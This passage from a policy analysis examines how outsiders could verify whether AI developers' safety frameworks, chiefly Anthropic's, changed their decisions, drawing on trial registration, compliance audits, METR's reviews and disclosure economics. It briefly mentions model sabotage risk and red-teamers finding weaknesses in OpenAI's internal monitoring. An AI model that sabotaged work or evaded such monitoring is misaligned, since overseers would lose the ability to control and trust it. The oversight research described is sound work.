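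Williams and Freund describe the goals as non-binding, and Mowshowitz complains that they are not commitments. The goals can still be useful evidence, since a goal can influence staff without binding them. The bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't publish what it would have done without each goal. Its staff may have planned to finish the jailbreak system in October anyway. Before publishing a goal, Anthropic could seal the team's existing schedule and staffing plan, then later compare both with what happened.

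In the October version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Two of the goals, comprehensive records of AI development and automated investigations of attacks, were still open in October, with a target of 1 January 2027. If Anthropic finishes them early, messages from November could show whether the declaration was the reason.

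### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has long had a problem with researchers choosing what to report after seeing the results. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers can decide afterwards which of these was the main outcome, they have several chances to find a benefit. Trial registration requires them to name the main outcome in a public database in advance.

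*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so many more might have reported success without registration.

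Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They found little support for some rival explanations. For example, researchers compared drugs with placebos about equally often in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

Other studies give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

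Registration also does little good if nobody checks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans and found unexplained discrepancies in 58, including 365 new outcomes that researchers had added without saying so. Each check took between one and seven hours. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. An AI developer should therefore decide in advance who will open its sealed plans and where that person will publish the differences.

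In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests to decide whether a model was near a threshold. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These points are reasonable, but the change leaves staff freer to choose tests after seeing some results. Goldacre and colleagues treated a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had openly declared the change. A developer could likewise record the old test, the new one and the reason for switching before it sees the new results.

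The comparison with medicine has limits. In a trial, registration fixes the question, and a control group shows what happens without the drug. A model release has no control group, so the sealed plan must also serve as the baseline, and any flaw in the plan carries over into the estimate. Writing the plan can also influence the decision, whereas registering a trial doesn't change how patients respond to the drug. A developer may also release only a few major models a year, compared with thousands of trials in medicine.

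### Reading old versions of a framework

Old versions of a framework are the only dated records that outsiders can often inspect. A reader can compare two versions to find requirements the company removed or weakened, then check which decisions it was facing at the time.

A full comparison of policy versions can reveal changes that the company's summary doesn't highlight. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's web page on policy versions didn't highlight the change, though a marked-up document linked from the page did discuss it. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. It had still specified which abilities would call for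 protection beyond ASL-3.

**Version 2.2, May 2025.** On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. In addition to its argument about biological weapons, Anthropic said that few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. It also said that the main danger from AI that could automate research was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

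Critics replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff, because Anthropic hadn't said how many people could access the systems that process model weights. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that ignores employees may not stop outsiders either. Critics also thought Anthropic understated how much theft mattered for research automation, since a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

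The timing led some to suspect that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard, but there are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Or the amendment may have settled a real dispute over what the clause meant, since Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered technical employees. Two internal dates would help decide between these explanations: when staff concluded that they couldn't rule out the biology threshold, and when the security team last checked its protections against the old text.

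**Version 3.3, May 2026.** A year later Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers | Functionally substitute for scarce expertise |
| Who the attackers are | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
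| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None given | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

Under the revision, a model must provide more help to meet the threshold, but the weapon it helps with can be less destructive. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely, and the new text gives evaluators something more specific to test. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

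That description is hard to accept in full. By August Anthropic thought its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift, yet it judged them to be below the new threshold. A change that can move a model from possibly over the threshold to below it is substantive, even if the new test is better. Mowshowitz's broader complaint about the policy, that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one, applies here.

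The Anthropic Roadmap also still used the old wording in October 2026. It described the point at which models could "significantly help" such teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19, and Anthropic promised in it to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses once the company determined that models could do so. Anthropic may simply not have updated the text, but the wording gives an investigator reason to ask whether anyone at the company assessed its models against it before 26 May.

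## Audits and outside reviews of the records

How much access an outsider needs depends on the question. For example, an outsider would need access to Anthropic's files to check whether staff assessed its models against the old weapons threshold before the company rewrote it.

| Question | What the outsider needs to see |
|---|---|
| Did the company publish its reports on time? | Public documents |
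| Did the right people approve a release? | Board minutes, approval messages and signed records |
| Did staff run the required tests before launch? | Dated test results and interviews with the testers |
| Were the safeguards working? | System settings and logs, plus a chance to test the system |
| Is the risk low enough? | The unredacted risk assessment and the data behind it |
| Did the framework change the decision? | The plan from before the review, messages about each change, and interviews with commercial and safety staff |

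Documents alone may not even show whether a developer followed its safety framework. Approval records would probably not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for its contractors, but an auditor with a contractor's login could have found out by asking the model a few questions that the classifiers were meant to block.

### How a compliance review works

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how an outside firm could check whether a developer follows its own framework, and compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and confidential material, but little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review. Consultancies,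 law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors also have weaknesses, so a developer might do best to hire an accounting firm that subcontracts AI experts.

Reviewers could use four kinds of information. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources show what staff do day to day, through interviews, message threads and meetings the reviewer attends. Technical sources include system logs and tests of the live models. Each kind gives reviewers better evidence than the one before it and exposes more of the company's secrets.

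The reviewer also needs a way to test promises that are often vague. One option is to grade each promise as written, and another is to turn it into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. In one of the paper's examples, a company that wants its safety case to stay accurate after a release adopts five controls, including naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection.

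Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Test | Grade the framework as written | A few controls | A full set of controls |
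| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its rules | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions in their first review.

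The main risks of outside reviews are leaks and wrong answers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Attackers have also targeted AI evaluators. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, mentions two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

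A reviewer may also be lenient to keep a large client, or may wrongly accuse a company that has followed its rules. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a written finding that they knew of a danger could later help prove negligence. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, which a small developer may not be able to spare.

A developer could pass even the comprehensive review with a framework that had never affected a decision. In the safety-case example, the reviewer could mark all five controls "yes" without learning whether any launch date had changed. The minimalist reviewer might never see a launch plan. The comprehensive reviewer could read the messages in which staff changed the plan, but would be looking for missed procedures. Release schedules are some of the most important evidence of whether a framework had an effect, but Homewood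 and colleagues mention them as an example of commercial information that a review might leak.

The rule that some work must wait until safeguards are in place could produce useful evidence as a side effect. If a reviewer found a safeguard missing and the company postponed a launch it had already scheduled, the dated finding and the original schedule would together be strong evidence that the framework changed the company's decision.

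### Anthropic's annual review

Anthropic's commitment to a roughly annual procedural review is at least a year and a half old, since Homewood and colleagues cited it in 2025, so at least one review should have taken place by now. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a result, and it doesn't commit to publishing one in version 3.4 of its policy. Even the minimalist version described above includes a public statement that a review took place.

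The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on schedule, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted versions, and whether the board got its quarterly updates on suspected breaches. Publishing the findings would help settle complaints such as the one about the Mythos risk analysis.

### A counterfactual audit

The retrospective panel described earlier would examine two years of decisions once. An auditor could ask the same question every year by adding five steps to the compliance review:

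1. **Sample the decisions.** The auditor builds a list of releases, internal deployments and training runs from computing bookings and software records, and picks cases at random. A list from the safety team might leave out decisions that nobody referred to it.
2. **Obtain the earlier plan.** The auditor looks for the last plan from before the safety review and checks it against papers that the company can't edit, such as a cloud provider's booking confirmation or a customer's copy of a contract.
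3. **Trace each change.** For every difference between the plan and the outcome, the auditor finds the message or meeting where it first came up, and notes who asked for it and whether they cited a clause.
4. **Interview both sides.** Commercial and safety staff explain the change separately.
5. **Rate the evidence.** Two auditors rate each case without seeing each other's answers.

A simple scale would be enough for the last step:

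| Rating | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company carried out its original plan |
| 1 | The plan changed, but nobody cited the framework |
| 2 | Someone cited a clause, but another explanation fits about as well |
| 3 | Someone cited a clause, commercial staff wanted to go ahead without the change, and the records count against the main rival explanations |

Based on public evidence, Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards would get a 2 at most, because nobody outside the company has seen the earlier plan. The company's six-week pretraining delay would get a 1, because Amodei didn't cite the policy when he announced it.

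For a few of the cases rated 0, the auditor should also look at earlier drafts, in case the framework had already shaped the plan.

Small samples also limit what the audit can show. Suppose a company makes 40 decisions in a year and the auditor examines 12. If the framework changed eight of the 40, the sample has a 4% chance of containing none of them, and if it changed two, the chance is 48%. An auditor who found three changed decisions among the 12 would estimate ten for the year, but the true number could plausibly be from 4 to 21. Like the panel, the auditor should therefore also examine every case near a threshold, but report those cases separately so that they don't distort the estimate.

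The workload seems manageable. METR's largest assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If one person needed two weeks to review each decision, which is a guess, the same effort would cover 13 decisions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews examine whether the assessments are adequate rather than whether the safety framework changed Anthropic's decisions, but they show what a reviewer with access can find.

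In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted draft of an internal critique and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its argument depended on. It could not publish the answers. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

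The review with the clearest results, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

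The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%, so METR considered the survey weak evidence that the risk was very low. METR also objected to the wording. Anthropic had told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling its next safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

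Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the expected changes.

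METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The five follow-up conversations are also relevant to whether the framework distorted Anthropic's judgment. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, and in this case Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A counterfactual auditor would ask for the messages themselves, and would ask the four people whose final answer was "unlikely" what had changed their minds.

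METR's review came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic launched the model in February, and METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### The August report and other developers

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misaligned models on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. The second drew on a much deeper investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let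 it use its models for free.

This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

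Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A counterfactual auditor could similarly publish the rating for each decision and list the kinds of record behind it, while keeping the launch plans private.

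The review may have affected a decision. Five days after METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's work may have prompted this, or Anthropic may have reached its conclusion first. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have seen a draft before 5 November. The dates when Anthropic received that draft and made its own determination would help show which explanation is correct.

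Most outside reviews of Anthropic's reports have so far been voluntary. Its policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will probably be the first to require such a review. Anthropic says it will ask the reviewers to publish their review within 30 days of receiving the report. They must address the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, but they need not address what the company had planned before it assessed the risk.

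Outsiders have published less about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of trying to defeat it. These are useful checks on safeguards, but there appears to be no public outside review of whether Google, Meta or OpenAI complied with its framework, or of whether any developer's framework changed a release.

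### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how a company hires its auditor can matter a great deal. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

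The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers back-checked the auditors by repeating a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

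Anthropic's arrangements fall between the two systems. It chooses its own reviewers for Risk Reports, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its choices. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't live with, be related to or be romantically involved with anyone who works there. These rules don't expressly cover the firm that does the annual procedural review. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious reason to please its client. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and Anthropic might not invite a harsh reviewer back.

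METR also has an unusual conflict of interest in judging whether safety frameworks changed developers' decisions, because the frameworks were its idea. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so there is little sign that it is lenient with the company. But an organisation that promoted frameworks would like to find that they work, so an audit of what developers would have done without them should include someone who doubts their effect.

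Developers could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund that assigns reviewers at random. But few organisations understand frontier models well enough to do the reviews, and choosing from only three wouldn't be very random. Back-checks would be easier to arrange. A second team could re-rate a quarter of the cases from the same files, without knowing the first team's answers. This would expose careless or lenient ratings. However, unlike engineers measuring the particles from a chimney, reviewers can't measure what a company would have done without its framework, so a back-check wouldn't reveal an error that both teams shared.

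### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reported in September that Amodei had promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring such access by law. Mowshowitz lists this requirement as the third of Amodei's five principles for legislation.

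Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. METR's team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

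Embedded evaluators could solve the hardest problem in a counterfactual audit, which is finding the original plan. An evaluator who attends a launch meeting knows what the company intended at the time and doesn't have to reconstruct it later from files and memories. Anthropic says evaluators will be able to follow its decisions about building and deploying models and speak directly to staff. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will also monitor how the company divides its computing power. That information could show whether a delayed training run had ever been scheduled.

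Some of the promises are weaker in practice than they sounded. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This is compatible with a promise not to edit conclusions, but the November assessment shows how much evidence redactions can remove. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

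In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR might have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

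Gyges was writing about the September commitment. A law could meet part of his objection by making access compulsory, but it wouldn't remove the social ties, which may grow stronger when evaluators share an office with the people they assess. Lawmakers could require evaluators to rotate between companies, as accounting rules require lead auditors to do. Accenture has far more staff than METR but raises a different concern, because it makes money by helping businesses use AI. Homewood and colleagues warn against reviewers who sell other services to the companies they review.

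Anthropic says the evaluators' tasks are to verify its safety practices, report incidents, assess its models and monitor progress. It hasn't asked them to find out what it would have done without its framework, though they may already have some of the evidence. METR's team had been inside the company for more than six weeks when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, so its members may know whether the company had planned a training run for November.

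## Why developers rarely publish evidence of costly framework decisions

Developers publish almost no evidence that their safety frameworks have cost them money, even though such evidence could reassure regulators and customers, attract safety-minded researchers and make the developers' future promises more believable. Anthropic, for example, announced its six-week training delay but did not publish the original schedule.

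A sceptic could take the scarcity of published evidence as a sign that frameworks have rarely led developers to make costly decisions. Economists have a precise version of this argument, which applies here only if its assumptions hold.

### Why silence can count as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can say as little as he likes. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he tells them the true number.

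Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing too, which lowers the expected average of the remaining students to 2.45. This continues until only the students with the worst grades have nothing to gain by revealing them.

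By the same logic, the developer with the best evidence that its framework affected its decisions would publish first. Readers would then think less of developers that hadn't published, and the one with the next best evidence would follow. Eventually only developers with nothing to report would stay silent.

The argument depends on several conditions. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, that buyers can check sellers' claims for free, and that buyers know the seller is informed. He also assumes that buyers are identical, so they agree on which boxes are better. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to tell when the seller is holding something back, which amounts to being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

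Safety frameworks don't meet these conditions. Outsiders don't know whether a company has ever written an override record, and checking one takes an audit. They may also disagree about whether an override is good news.

### Costs and missing records

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when disclosure has a cost. A company then reveals its information only if the news is good enough to be worth that cost. In Smith's version of the model, the threshold satisfies this equation:

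lowest value worth disclosing − cost of disclosure = average value among those who stay silent

Suppose each student who reveals a grade takes a penalty equivalent to 0.3 grade points. Students below 2.6 will stay silent, and employers will expect their grades to average 2.3. A student with exactly 2.6 gets the same result either way, since 2.6 minus the penalty is also 2.3. As Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a higher fixed penalty means a higher threshold for disclosure. With a penalty of 1.0, no student would reveal a grade.

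Smith also points out that disclosure doesn't raise the average price investors pay across all companies, because good news about one company lowers investors' opinion of the silent ones. Companies as a group would therefore save money by agreeing never to disclose, even if the public would learn something useful from the disclosures. Developers might similarly be comfortable with nobody publishing override records, though there is no evidence that they have agreed to this.

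Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but 20% of students have lost their transcripts. Students who still have theirs now stay silent if their grades are below about 2.6, which is also the grade employers expect from any silent student. If half the students have lost their transcripts, that figure rises to about 2.8, close to the overall average of 3.0. Silence is a weaker sign of bad results when evidence is more often missing for innocent reasons.

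### What a developer's silence implies

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 30 of 100 developers made at least one costly decision in the past two years because their safety frameworks required it, and the other 70 made no such decision. Only the 30 could publish a convincing record of one.

| Assumption | Developers that publish | Silent developers with a costly decision | Chance that a silent developer had one |
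|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 have good records and publish them | 30 | 0 of 70 | 0% |
| 15 have good records and all 15 publish | 15 | 15 of 85 | 18% |
| 15 have good records but only 3 publish | 3 | 27 of 97 | 28% |
| Nobody publishes | 0 | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Grossman's argument corresponds to the first row, where silence proves that the framework forced no decisions. The second row reflects missing records, and the third adds a downside to disclosure. Real developers are probably closest to the third or fourth row, since they publish so little about internal disputes of any kind. A reader who began at 30% should therefore stay near 30%, and one who began at 5% for other reasons also has little reason to change that estimate.

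Developers have less excuse for not publishing a document when outsiders know it exists. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have information but withhold it, disclosure costs are the more likely reason. Anthropic must have had some kind of launch plan for Claude Opus 4 in early 2025, so outsiders' not having seen one is probably not due to a lack of paperwork.

Companies in these models publish good news and hide bad news, but Anthropic has published missed deadlines and disabled classifiers while saying little about plans its framework changed. Smith notes that real managers often disclose bad news too, perhaps to build a reputation for being forthcoming or to avoid lawsuits for staying quiet. Either motive could explain Anthropic's disclosures of bad news. Anthropic may say little about changed plans because it doesn't regard a record of an override as good news.

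### Few conflicts to report

The simplest explanation is that frameworks rarely force costly decisions. Karnofsky's account partly supports this, because he credits the RSP with stronger safeguards but not with delaying any release. Anthropic also says it introduced its ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost. If this explanation is right, an auditor who picked decisions at random would find few in which a developer had changed a commercial plan because of a framework clause.

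But an auditor might find equally few if the framework shaped plans before anyone could object. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that its policy had helped frame discussions about project timelines and headcount. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says that work on its Roadmap requires collaboration "(and in some cases sacrifices)" from several parts of the company, and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Such a sacrifice might be a budget that a product team never received, which nobody would think to announce.

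### A record as an admission

An override record also shows what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer publishes a record that its framework stopped it from selling a model without biology filters. A safety advocate may be pleased that the framework worked, but a regulator may be more interested in the head of product who wanted to sell the model without the filters, and a journalist would probably write the headline about her.

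This explanation is conjecture, as no developer appears to have given it as a reason. If it is right, companies will tend to present costly decisions as their leaders' choices and leave out the opposing argument. Amodei's account of the training delay fits that pattern. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and mentions no one who wanted to go ahead. But he would have written much the same if nobody had wanted to go ahead.

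The public's limited attention may add to the effect. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that expects the public to remember one sentence about a delay will probably make that sentence about responsibility rather than an internal argument.

Developers may also worry about legal exposure. An override record, like a compliance reviewer's findings, could help a plaintiff prove negligence if a safeguard later failed. It could also lead a regulator to ask why the company had sold an earlier model without the same protection. Homewood and colleagues expect that legal teams might need to oversee which documents a company gives to compliance reviewers, especially when confidentiality or other legal risks are a concern. That makes the explanation plausible, but the claim that lawyers have stopped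 any developer from publishing an override record is still conjecture.

### What Anthropic allows itself to redact

There is better evidence that developers want to protect commercial and security information. Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report and allows for others.

| Ground | What it covers | How it could apply to an override record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Export controls, national security restrictions, contracts with third parties | A partner's contract that fixed the original launch date |
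| Intellectual property | Technical details, training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information" | The launch plan and revenue forecast |
| Public safety | Information that someone could exploit to cause harm | The weakness that led reviewers to delay the model |
| Privacy | Personal information about individuals | The names of the people who disagreed |

The second ground, confidential business information, is broad enough to cover almost everything that would make an override record persuasive. It covers an embarrassing launch plan, for example, even though embarrassment is not itself a listed ground.

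Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". When a report gets a full outside review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They comment publicly on whether the redactions reasonably balance Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report.

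These rules partly meet Milgrom's condition that the audience can detect withholding, but they work only for material that Anthropic puts in the report. The policy doesn't require a Risk Report to include the plan that the company abandoned. If Anthropic leaves that plan out, there is no redaction to disclose, and an outside reviewer may never learn that it existed.

Competitors could learn a lot from such a plan. For example, it might show that customers were ready to pay $25 million for a model without filters, which would help a rival with looser rules. Smith explains that companies tend to withhold good news when it would encourage competitors to produce more.

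If commercial secrecy is the main obstacle, developers should be more willing to discuss old decisions than current ones. In August 2026, Anthropic described the training it had discarded in February and the freeze it had imposed in April. This fits the prediction, although the company didn't attribute either decision to its framework.

### Criticism, staff time and poor records

A public exchange from May 2024 comes closest to a direct explanation from inside a developer. Anthropic had just described its first months under the RSP, including a new process for reporting breaches of the policy. A reader asked why it didn't share more details, saying the only harm they could imagine was that the details might look weak. Grossman's apple buyers reason in essentially the same way when a seller withholds information.

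An Anthropic employee replied that sharing internal documents "eats a bunch of time in reviewing it before release", and that someone might jump to conclusions from a misinterpretation. The reader mostly withdrew the suspicion, agreeing that companies don't get enough credit for sharing good policies and can suffer when critics read them uharitably. Another participant was less convinced, and thought that at worst a few people would say mean things about the process and call for government oversight, which seemed a minor harm.

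The employee was speaking informally about a reporting process, not about overrides. Anthropic also published the rules for that process in December 2025, so these concerns evidently didn't prevent publication. Still, the remark is first-hand evidence that staff time and hostile readings influence what the company shares.

Hostile readings of a disclosure may matter more when rivals disclose nothing. Anthropic drew headlines when it admitted that its biology classifiers had been off for contractors, while a competitor with the same gap could have avoided them by keeping quiet. This comparison may deter developers from publishing override records, though that is conjecture. If it does, they should object less to a rule that requires all developers to publish at once.

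Compiling a record also takes work. Homewood and colleagues say a compliance review may take longer when the relevant information is scattered across teams. Reconstructing a launch decision probably takes longer for the same reason. Someone would have to find the original plan, ask several departments what happened and get a lawyer to read the result.

In some cases the plan may no longer exist. It is not known whether developers routinely lose or overwrite such plans, and only someone with access to their files could find out.

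| Explanation | What it predicts | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Costly decisions are rare | Random audits find few changed plans | Some, from Karnofsky and Anthropic |
| The framework acts early | Safeguards enter first drafts after someone cites a clause | Some, from Karnofsky and Anthropic |
| A record is an admission | Companies credit their leaders and omit the losing argument | Conjecture |
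| Legal exposure | Companies share more when courts can't use the records | Conjecture |
| Commercial and security secrets | Companies discuss old decisions more readily than current ones | Fairly good for secrecy in general, from Anthropic's redaction rules |
| Criticism that silent rivals escape | Companies accept a rule that binds everyone | Conjecture, apart from one employee's remark about misreadings |
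| Staff time | Companies publish more as records become cheaper to compile | One employee's remark; Homewood and colleagues on reviews |
| Poor records | Auditors often can't find the original plan | Conjecture |

Several of these reasons probably apply at once. For example, a company might have only two overrides in a year, one involving a security weakness and the other involving a plan that nobody kept a record of.

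### Remedies

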